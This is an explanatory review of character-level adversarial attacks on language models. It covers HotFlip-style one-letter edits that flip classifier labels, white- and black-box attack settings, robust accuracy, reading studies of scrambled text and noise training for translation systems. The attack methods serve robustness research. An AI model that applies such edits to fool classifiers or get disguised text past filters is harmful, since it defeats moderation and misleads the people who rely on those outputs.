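# Character-level and spelling-noise attacks on neural language models

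## What is a character-level attack, and why can one letter change a model's answer?

A character-level attack is a deliberate change to a few characters of a text that makes a language-processing model give a wrong output but leaves the text understandable to people. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a one-letter example from a classifier that sorted news items into four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. One item reported the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto and ended with the words "in a mood of optimism". The classifier put it under World with 57% probability. When "mood" became "mooP", the classifier put it under Sci/Tech with 95% probability. In a second item, about the British politician Gordon Brown, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moved the answer from World (75%) to Business (94%).

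Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The term also covers larger alterations. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) separates attacks on characters from attacks that replace whole words or add sentences. Most character-level attacks need to change more than one letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed their program to alter up to 10% of an item's characters. On average, it altered 4.18% to get a wrong answer, or about eight characters in an item of 200.

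A text classifier gives a text a score for each label on a fixed list. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. An attack succeeds if it makes another label more probable than the right one. The right label for the Soweto item had a probability of only 57%, so a fairly small shift could change the answer.

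The translation model in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) has an encoder, which turns the input sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time. Each output word depends on the decoder's internal state, the previous output word and a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. A misspelled input word can therefore spoil its own translation and the words that follow. Because a sentence has many acceptable translations, researchers usually measure the harm with a score such as BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

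### Four input formats

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into units, or tokens, and looks each one up in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vocabulary assigns every token a whole number, which the model uses to fetch a vector from a table. The number doesn't encode the token's spelling, so the model can fetch unrelated vectors for two strings that differ by one letter. One of the strings may also have no entry in the vocabulary. What happens to a misspelled word depends on how large the tokens are.

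Older models mostly took in whole words. Translation models of the mid-2010s typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, according to Sennrich and colleagues. Any string outside the list is an out-of-vocabulary word, and the standard treatment, described in *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021), is to replace every such string with the same symbol, UNK, for "unknown". The model then cannot tell "mooP" from "doctro" or from a rare surname. Almost any typo therefore deletes the word from the model's input, but an attacker can substitute another word only if the typo happens to spell one.

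**Subword tokens** are pieces of words, and they exist largely to get rid of UNK. Sennrich and colleagues built them with byte pair encoding, which they adapted from data compression. The algorithm splits each word of a training text into single characters and adds a mark at the end of the word. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. In their toy example, which uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", four merges produce "r" plus the end mark, "lo", "low", and "er" plus the end mark. The new word "lower" then splits into "low" and "er".

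The same four merges split "lowre", a misspelling of "lower", into "low", "r", "e" and the end mark, so only the stem stays intact. They split another misspelling, "lwoer", into "l", "w", "o" and "er", which keeps only the ending. Each misspelling turns two familiar pieces into four, most of them meaningless.

Real tokenizers behave the same way. The table shows "doctor" and the typo "doctro" in each format. The subword rows and the byte row come from Altıntaş and colleagues, who ran the tokenizers of Google's mBERT, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.2 and Google's byte model ByT5. The mark ## means a piece continues a word.

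| Input format | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | doctor | UNK |
| Subwords, mBERT | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| Subwords, GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Subwords, Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| Characters | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| Bytes, ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

The pieces can mislead the model because they have their own meanings. In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), the tokenizer of BERT (a widely used language model that Google released in 2018) splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". "Nat" is a word for a supporter of national independence. Other pieces are so rare that the model has had little training on them. "Assembly" is one token, but *LiteToken* (2026) shows that "asssembly" can split into two, and the second, "sembly", hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Some typos do much less damage. In *Adv-BERT*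 (2020), "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which is the correct split with one extra letter at the end.

A one-letter change can also mislead a model without splitting the word into smaller tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them to complete "The number of days in a week is". When they changed "week" to "weak", six of the fourteen answered incorrectly, although both words have their own tokens.

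In the **character** format every letter is a token, so a misspelling produces a new sequence of known tokens and no UNK. A character model can still be fooled, as the *HotFlip* classifier was. Its first stage ran 1,000 pattern detectors along each word, six letters at a time, and combined their responses into a vector for the word. One changed letter falls inside as many as six of those windows. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up which known words had vectors closest to those of misspelled words. When "local" became "loral", the closest words were "moral" and "coral". "Taln", from "talk", was close to "tall", "tale" and "talent", and "owered", from "lowered", was close to "powered".

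Their explanation is that a word model maps all these strings to the same UNK token, whereas a character model computes a vector for any string, and that vector may be close to the vector of a wrong word. The attacker can then steer the model as well as remove words from its input. They chose the examples from cases where the original word was no longer among the five nearest words, so the list doesn't show how often this happens.

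Computers store text as **bytes**, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Under UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, so for plain English a byte model and a character model receive the same sequence. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. *Bolmo* (2025) points out that UTF-8 is itself the tokenizer for byte models, with a vocabulary of 256, though writers often call these models "tokenizer-free".

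Smaller units make the input longer. In the multilingual web corpus that Xue and colleagues used, one subword token corresponded to 4.1 bytes on average. The attention step in a transformer, the standard design of current language models, compares every position with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length. For the same text, attention over bytes therefore takes about seventeen times as much computation as attention over subwords. This is the main reason subwords became the standard. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that the best large language models still rely on them almost exclusively. That may change, since Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that byte models with some added training techniques outperformed subword models as model size grew. For now, most deployed models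 break up a misspelled word much as the middle rows of the table show.

### Character edits and edit distance

A character edit is one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of neighbouring characters. The *HotFlip* examples include an insertion ("past" to "pas!t") and a deletion ("actor" to "actr"). Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the other two with "nice", which becomes "nite" by substitution and "ncie" by a swap. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) still defines character-level attacks by these four operations. Typists make the same edits by accident, but an attacker chooses an edit for its effect, as spammers do when they disguise a word to get past a filter.

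Researchers mostly measure how far a text has moved from the original by edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Swapping two adjacent letters does not count as a single edit. Swapping the "a" and "u" in "beautiful" to get "beuatiful" therefore gives a distance of 2, because it takes either two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion.

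A computer finds the distance by building it up from the beginnings of the two strings. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\},$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution (or a free match). The convention matters when one compares papers. A limit of "one edit" that includes swaps permits "beuatiful", and a limit of Levenshtein distance 1 forbids it.

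### What the attacker knows and may change

In a **white-box** attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the input would raise the model's error. *HotFlip* works this way. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Some services return probabilities, which the attacker can use to check whether an edit has helped; others return only the final label. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes an indirect method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the same texts cause errors in the target model.

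White-box access is realistic for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. It also gives defenders a more informative test, because the attack is stronger. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their white-box attack succeeded far more often than a black-box attack that tried random character changes.

The attack surface is the full set of changed texts that the attacker may submit. It depends on which edits the rules allow, the budget (how many edits) and any other restrictions. *HotFlip* set a budget of 10% of the characters and barred edits that produced another word from the vocabulary. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) set the budget per word instead. Each word $x_i$ has a set $B(x_i)$ of permitted variants, which normally includes the word itself, and the attack surface $B(x)$ of a sentence contains every sentence made by choosing one variant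 of each word.

The number of possible edited versions of a text grows very quickly with its length. Using only lower-case letters, a single character edit can turn "mood" into 231 different strings: 126 by insertion, 100 by substitution, three by deletion and two by a swap. Ten words with about 230 variants each give more than $10^{23}$ versions of one short sentence, too many to run a model on them all.

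### Attacked accuracy and robust accuracy

That number is the reason why two measures of success exist side by side. Jones and colleagues write a model as a function $f$ and a test example as a text $x$ with its correct label $y$. An attack $a$ is a search procedure that takes $x$ and returns one changed text $a(x)$ from the attack surface. Attacked accuracy is the share of examples that the model still gets right on the texts that this search returns:

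$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{attack}}(f;a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over examples. Robust accuracy demands a correct answer on every text in the attack surface:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y].$$

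The minimum is 0 if any permitted variant $\tilde{x}$ gets a wrong answer. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed attacked accuracy, and it may be far lower, because a search that tries a few hundred of $10^{23}$ variants can easily miss the ones that cause errors.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 unaltered texts right. The same model gets 75 right when random typos are added, and only 40 when an attacker repeatedly queries it to find edits that cause errors. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 40%, not the 75% measured with random typos, and a better search might lower that bound further.

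Attacked accuracy can overstate how well a defence works, because a defence can raise the figure either by removing harmful variants from the attacker's reach or by merely making them harder to find. An example of the second is gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the weak spots in place. Wang and colleagues count it as a failed defence. A published figure for attacked accuracy means little unless it comes with the name of the attack and how much searching it did.

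Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy because it counts only the examples for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted variant makes the model answer wrongly. The true value lies between this lower bound and the upper bound. Jones and colleagues could compute robust accuracy exactly only because they designed their system to collapse the huge set of variants into a few cases.

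### Why text differs from images

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see. Capping the largest change is enough to keep the attack invisible. Letters can't be changed gradually, so a "d" either stays the same or becomes another character, and readers can see the change unless it uses look-alike or invisible characters. This also makes the attacker's search harder, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, and a tiny step from "d" doesn't produce another letter.

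Attacks on text usually have to leave it understandable to a reader. Edit distance is only a rough guide to that, since one deletion turns "ships" into "hips". Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out many such cases by barring edits that spell another known word, and they also tested the altered text on people. At least three crowd workers assigned a topic to each of 600 news items, half of which carried edits that had fooled the classifier. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. However, readers can often tell the topic of a news item from the words around a misspelling, so the small drop is better evidence that they could still identify the topic than that they recovered each damaged word.

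## How well do people read misspelled and scrambled words?

Skilled readers can usually understand text in which some words have scrambled letters, but they read it more slowly. Research on character-level attacks depends on this ability, because an attack counts only if people still understand the altered text. To support the assumption that they do, several papers cite a scrambled passage that spread on the internet in September 2003, or the 1976 thesis behind it.

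### The "Cambridge University" passage

The passage credits a researcher at Cambridge University with the finding that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The rest can supposedly be "a toatl mses", because people read whole words rather than single letters. Matt Davis, who studied language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, learned of the passage when a journalist asked one of his colleagues where it came from. He knew of nobody in the city doing such research, and he put up a web page in which he checks the passage line by line.

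Another website led Davis to Graham Rawlinson, who wrote a PhD thesis on letter position at Nottingham University in 1976. The thesis remained unpublished, but Rawlinson described it in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*. He wrote that randomising the middle letters of words had "little or no effect" on skilled readers' ability to understand a text, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on an A4 page. This claim about understanding leaves open whether people read such a page as quickly as a normal one.

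The Cambridge attribution and the claim that only the outer letters matter are therefore both false. Davis scrambled three sentences from BBC News by the passage's own rule. The first, which begins "A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont", is fairly easy to read. The third, "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", is much harder. It stands for "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient". The rule also gives readers no way to tell "salt" from "slat". Clive Tooth, a visitor to the page, sent in a sentence with several solutions. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the shapers had points and pleats.

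The passage is easy to read because the scrambling is limited and the text is fairly predictable. Davis counts eight unaltered words out of fifteen in the sentence that says the letters can be "a total mess". Words of two or three letters cannot change under the rule, and many of them are grammatical words such as "the" and "and", so the sentence structure survives. None of the scrambled words spells another word. The passage also does not always follow the rule. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* that it contains deletions, insertions and replacements as well as jumbled letters. For example, "iprmoetnt" has an "e" in place of the "a" in "important".

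The remark about whole words is partly right. People don't normally read a word one letter at a time, and mixed capitals ("CaSe MiXiNg") slow them down, which suggests that the shape of the word matters. But Davis cites a 2003 experiment by Pelli, Farell and Moore in which people reading words through visual noise did only as well as they could have by recognising the individual letters.

### Masked priming

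Psychologists use masked priming to measure how closely readers match a misspelling to a real word. A participant sees a row of hash signs, then a string of lower-case letters (the prime) for about 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and then a string in capitals (the target). The participant presses a button to indicate whether the target is a real word. If people recognise DESIGN sooner after "desgin" than after an unrelated string such as "cbhaux", the time saved is the priming effect. Researchers take a larger effect to mean that the prime and the target are more alike to the reader (Adelman and Trifonova, 2026, *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*).

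Early results seemed to support the popular passage. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Forster and colleagues in which showing people "gadren" first helped them recognise GARDEN as much as showing them the correct spelling did. Later studies found that misspellings with a missing letter ("blck" for BLACK) or an extra one ("juastice" for JUSTICE) also help.

A much larger experiment found that even small changes slow word recognition. In *A behavioral database for masked form priming*, Adelman, Johnson and colleagues tested over 1,000 people with 420 six-letter words and 28 kinds of prime. Their measurements were precise enough for a difference of 2.9 milliseconds between two kinds of prime to be statistically significant. A correctly spelled prime saved 42.7 milliseconds compared with unrelated letters. The table gives the average saving for primes with one character edit, with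 DESIGN as the example.

| Edit | At the beginning | Inside the word | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | edsign, 29.0 ms | desgin, 31.4 ms | desing, 32.5 ms |
| Deletion | not tested | dsign, 29.6 ms | desig, 34.2 ms |
| Insertion | mdesign, 26.7 ms | desrign, 29.0 ms | designl, 33.7 ms |
| Substitution | pesign, 29.2 ms | desihn, 22.7 ms | desigj, 29.5 ms |

All of these misspellings produce more than half of the priming effect, but none produces as much as the correct spelling. Swapping inner letters saves 11 milliseconds less than the correct spelling does, so the equal priming found in the 1987 study did not replicate at this scale.

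Heavier scrambling does much more harm. "Dgsien" keeps the outer letters in place and all the right letters between them, as the Cambridge passage requires, but it saves only 9.9 milliseconds because two distant letters have changed places. "Dzbtkn", which keeps only the outer letters, has no significant effect. Wrong letters also seem to be worse than missing ones, since "degn" saves 24.9 milliseconds and "dewvgn" saves 14.9. Adelman and colleagues caution that they had no unrelated four-letter prime for comparison with "degn", so part of that gap may come from its length.

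In the substitution row, a wrong letter inside the word reduced priming more than a wrong letter at either end, which contradicts the idea that inner letters matter less. Adelman and colleagues call this surprising, since people asked to report the letters of a briefly shown string do better with the outer ones. An earlier study in French also found a different pattern.

Masked priming has an important limit as evidence about attacks. Participants see each word alone, and when the target is a real word, they see it spelled correctly right after the prime. A reader of attacked text never sees the correct spelling and has to work out the word from the misspelling and the rest of the sentence.

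### How much scrambling slows reading

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty whole sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers swapped letters in all content words (nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning) longer than four letters, about 40% of the words. They compared normal text with text whose swaps were inside the words, at their ends or at their beginnings. A comprehension question followed 30% of the sentences.

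| Text | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Looks back | Mean fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Inner letters | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| Word endings | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Word beginnings | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. The "looks back" column gives the share of fixations that returned to earlier text. The normal speed of 255 words per minute is typical for adults. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and estimated 238 words per minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction.

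Scrambling reduced the students' reading speed by 11% for inner letters, 26% for endings and 36% for beginnings. (The paper prints 12% for inner letters, but the speeds it reports give 11%, as does Davis.) At these speeds, a twelve-word sentence takes 2.8 seconds to read in normal spelling and 4.4 seconds with scrambled beginnings. Scrambled endings were slower to read than scrambled inner letters mainly because the students needed more fixations. The mean fixation times, 246 and 244 milliseconds, did not differ significantly.

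The students answered the comprehension questions with high accuracy, which fits Rawlinson's claim, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. Rayner and colleagues add that scrambling a whole text would slow readers more than their measurements show, because they left most words intact. They also cite a study in which swapping letters across the boundary between two parts of a word disrupted reading more than swapping letters within one part, so "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine".

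Xiong, Qiao and Legge (2019) later found the same order, with scrambling disrupting reading most at the beginnings of words, less at the endings, and least in the inner letters. In central vision, the scrambled words also slowed reading of the unaltered words around them. The results may not apply equally to all readers. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* notes that most of this research has tested young adults.

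Substituted letters hinder reading much more than swapped ones. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, in which readers took twice as long when inner letters were replaced by similar-looking ones ("pncblem" for "problem"). With dissimilar letters, reading took three times as long when the substitutions were inside the word ("prkylem") or at its end ("problky"), and four times as long when they were at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also fell, except when the substitutes were inside the word and looked similar. These examples mostly contain two wrong letters per word, so a single substitution probably slows readers less.

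### The inner-letters rule

Sakaguchi and colleagues used these findings to design a test for spelling correctors. They jumbled, deleted or inserted only inner letters, as in "Cmbarigde", "Camridge" and "Cambpridge". They did not jumble words of three letters or fewer. Their corrector reads the first and last letters separately and ignores the order of the rest, so it relies on the same assumption as the test.

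Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, allow an attacker to change only a word's inner letters. The attacker may swap two neighbouring inner letters, delete or add an inner letter, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key on the keyboard. The attacker may not change words shorter than four letters or stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The paper cites Rawlinson and Davis as evidence that people can still understand the altered text.

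*HotFlip* also cites Rawlinson, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not limit where in a word a character could be changed. Their examples include "llps" for "Alps" and "owered" for "lowered". Both change the beginning of the word, where scrambling slowed Rayner's readers most.

The experiments support the rule best for swaps of neighbouring inner letters. These slowed reading by only 11% even though they affected about 40% of the words, whereas Pruthi and colleagues mostly study attacks that change one or two characters in a sentence. Support for inner substitutions is weak. Rayner and Kaiser found that replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones tripled reading time, as did replacing letters at the end of a word, and in the priming data a wrong inner letter was the most harmful single edit. Deletions and insertions did less harm at the end of a word than inside it in the priming data, so the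 rule forbids some edits that readers may find easier than the ones it permits.

The exemption for short words is sensible, since Davis thinks that intact short words help readers follow the grammar of a scrambled sentence. But Rayner and colleagues altered only words longer than four letters, so they did not measure what happens when short words change. The rule also does not guarantee that longer words keep their meaning. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention "place", which becomes "pace" when it loses an inner letter.

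Attackers also differ from psychologists in which words they alter. Rayner and colleagues altered every content word above a certain length, whether or not it mattered to the sentence. An attacker looks for the word that most affects the model's answer, which may be one that readers can't easily guess from the context. Average results from reading experiments may therefore overstate how often people recover the words that attackers alter.

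How much these gaps matter depends on what an attack has to achieve. If readers only need to understand the text eventually, it doesn't matter that they read more slowly, and many first-letter edits would be acceptable too. If the change has to escape notice, the rule permits many substitutions that readers would spot. Spammers don't have to follow the rule either way, so a model that withstands every permitted inner edit may still fail when someone changes a first letter.

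### Checks with readers of attacked text

The most direct evidence comes from people who read the attacked texts. *HotFlip* tested crowd workers on news items, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and less than two points lower on attacked ones. The classifier had labeled all the items correctly before the attack, but it got every attacked one wrong. On this task, the edits reduced the model's accuracy far more than the typical worker's.

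But the workers disagreed with the official topic of about one clean item in eight, although they could read every word. Some items probably fit more than one topic, which makes the check less sensitive to small losses of understanding. The median could also stay high even if a minority of workers struggled with the misspellings.

Pruthi and colleagues tested their attacks on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive or negative and detecting paraphrases. They chose these tasks because, they argued, one or two character edits do not change the right answer. A small check with readers could confirm this only roughly. If people read 50 attacked reviews and found that 48 kept their original sentiment, the 95% confidence interval for the share that lose it would run from about 1% to 14%.

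As with news topics, a reader can label sentiment correctly without recovering the misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues print an attacked review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness". The swapped letters in "beautiful" made the model label the review negative, but a reader could skip that word and still recognise praise from "triumph". Translation depends more on identifying the intended word, because a reader who thinks the writer meant "pace" when the writer meant "place" has misunderstood the sentence. To test for such misreadings, researchers would have to ask people to write down the words they think the writer intended.

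## How much damage do ordinary typos and random noise do?

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, which meant "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Attackers had used bulldozers before, so Israeli police suspected a threat and arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. In Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017), a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and said that officers released the man shortly afterwards.

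Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) cite the case as a warning in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* and say that the software mistook the word for another that differs by one character. But the man had made no typo. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified his caption as يصبحهم, a colloquial greeting that literally means "may He make them spend the morning". Some suspected that the software confused it with يذبحهم ("he will slaughter them"), which differs by one letter, and others suspected يصبهم, which lacks one letter and can mean "hurt". Another found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". None of them could confirm an explanation. The case is weak evidence about misspellings, though it shows how much harm an unchecked mistranslation can do.

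### Three translation systems under noise

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that translated transcripts of TED talks into English. Nematus, which used subword tokens, and char2char, which read and wrote single characters, were existing systems for German and Czech. Belinkov and Bisk trained the third system, charCNN, for French, German and Czech, on 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs per language. CharCNN built a vector for each word from its letters, using the same kind of pattern detectors as the *HotFlip* classifier.

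Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of translated texts with real misspellings, so they took misspellings from records of corrections. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history and were mostly wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb forms. The German errors came from Wikipedia and from language learners, and the Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers. Belinkov and Bisk then replaced every word in the test text for which they had a recorded error. This natural noise changed 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech.

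They also made four kinds of synthetic noise. "Swap" exchanges two neighbouring inner letters, so "noise" becomes "nosie". "Mid" shuffles all the inner letters ("nisoe"), and "Rand" shuffles the whole word ("iones"). "Key" replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). They applied each rule to every word, except that Swap and Mid skipped words shorter than four letters. The table gives the BLEU scores.

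| Language and system | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
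| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

One wrong key per word reduced Nematus's German BLEU score from 34.22 to 0.61, so almost nothing in the output matched the reference. The subword system lost the most from both swaps and keyboard typos. Natural errors lowered scores less, but they altered only about half of the words, so the columns don't show which kind of error is worse. When every word is edited, choosing the edits adds little damage. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou found that random edits reduced a German system to between 4 and 7 BLEU, and edits chosen with gradients reduced it to between 4 and 6.

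Belinkov and Bisk also tested translation models on a scrambled German version of the "Cambridge University" passage. A native speaker who didn't know the passage translated it without trouble. Char2char repeated the phrase "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", and Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output.

A spell checker did not solve the problem. Belinkov and Bisk ran text containing the natural errors through Google Translate, with and without corrections from Google's spell checker. In French, the errors lowered BLEU from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it to 21.4, recovering 18% of the loss. In German, the errors lowered it from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0, recovering 32%. In Czech, correction lowered the score further, from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often suggested a long list of Czech word forms, and Belinkov and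 Bisk always used the first one. A corrector that uses the grammar of the whole sentence might pick the right form more often.

### What a model learns from noisy training text

The first remedy that Belinkov and Bisk tried was to make the model ignore the order of letters. Their meanChar model represents a word $w$ with letters $c_1,\dots,c_n$ by the average of the letters' vectors:

$$v(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i).$$

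meanChar's sum of character vectors is the same in any order, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" get identical vectors and scrambling has no effect. However, different words such as "salt" and "slat" also get identical vectors. On clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 in French, about eight points below charCNN, and only 3.73 in Czech. It offers no protection when letters change. Keyboard typos reduced its French score to 4.27, and natural errors reduced it to 12.58.

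The other remedy was to train charCNN on noisy text. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training text with a noisy copy and then tested the model on every kind of noise. These are the French results:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
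| Key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Rand, Key and Natural mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of noise made the model robust to that kind and little else. After training on keyboard typos, it translated text full of them about as well as clean text, but it did slightly worse on natural errors than a model trained only on clean text. The one exception was that training on full scrambling also prepared the model for the milder swaps, though training on swaps did not prepare it for full scrambling.

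The pattern detectors suggest why. After training on fully scrambled words, each detector gave nearly equal weight to all the letters in its window, so the network had learned roughly the same average as meanChar, which helps little when a letter is wrong. Training on keyboard typos or natural errors produced much more varied detectors, and training on the mixture produced an intermediate amount of variation. Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different detectors specialise in different kinds of noise, which would explain how one model handled all three.

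The score of 36.00 for training on natural errors probably overstates how well the method works. The training and test errors came from the same list, which averaged fewer than three misspellings per word, so the model had already seen many of the exact misspellings in the test, whereas a new writer would make others. This training also lowered the score on clean French text by almost 14 points.

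Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors to find out why synthetic noise had prepared the model so badly. Of these, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Another 32% were missing letters, as in "sebst" for "selbst", and none of the four synthetic rules removes letters.

### Random edits that help with real misspellings

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They trained a transformer with a character-based encoder on the same TED talks, making one random edit to each of 40% of the words. The edits were equal shares of deletions ("whale" to "whle"), insertions ("wxhale"), substitutions ("whalz") and swaps ("wahle"), drawn anew on each pass through the training text. They tested the model on natural errors from the same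 kinds of sources that Belinkov and Bisk used, at several densities. The table shows BLEU for German.

| Misspelled words in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest density, the random edits recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, even though the model had never seen a natural error. They changed results on clean text by less than one point in each language.

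Much of the disagreement comes from deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not use. Karpukhin and colleagues retrained the German model, leaving out one kind of edit each time. At the highest density, the score dropped from 23.34 to 14.96 without deletions and to 18.81 without insertions, but only to 23.07 without swaps. The model trained without deletions scored only 2.5 points higher than one trained on clean text. In Belinkov and Bisk's German test, training on scrambling and keyboard typos together gained 1.6 points, so the two studies' results are fairly consistent when the kinds of edit are similar.

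Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters, so the encoder must learn to recognise letter patterns that have moved. Belinkov and Bisk also used an older type of network than Karpukhin and colleagues did, and trained it on one fixed copy of the text in which nearly every word could be wrong. The clean words in Karpukhin's mixture may explain why it did so little harm to ordinary translation, but neither study tested that separately.

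Belinkov and Bisk's main finding therefore needs qualifying, because training on synthetic noise helps with real errors to the extent that the synthetic edits resemble those errors. Even then the protection is partial, since the German score of 23.34 is far below the 34.20 for clean text.

In the German table, when 2.4% of the words contained an error, the model trained on clean text lost only 1.5 points, and training with random edits made almost no difference. That error rate is close to what occurs in real use. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, are misspelled.

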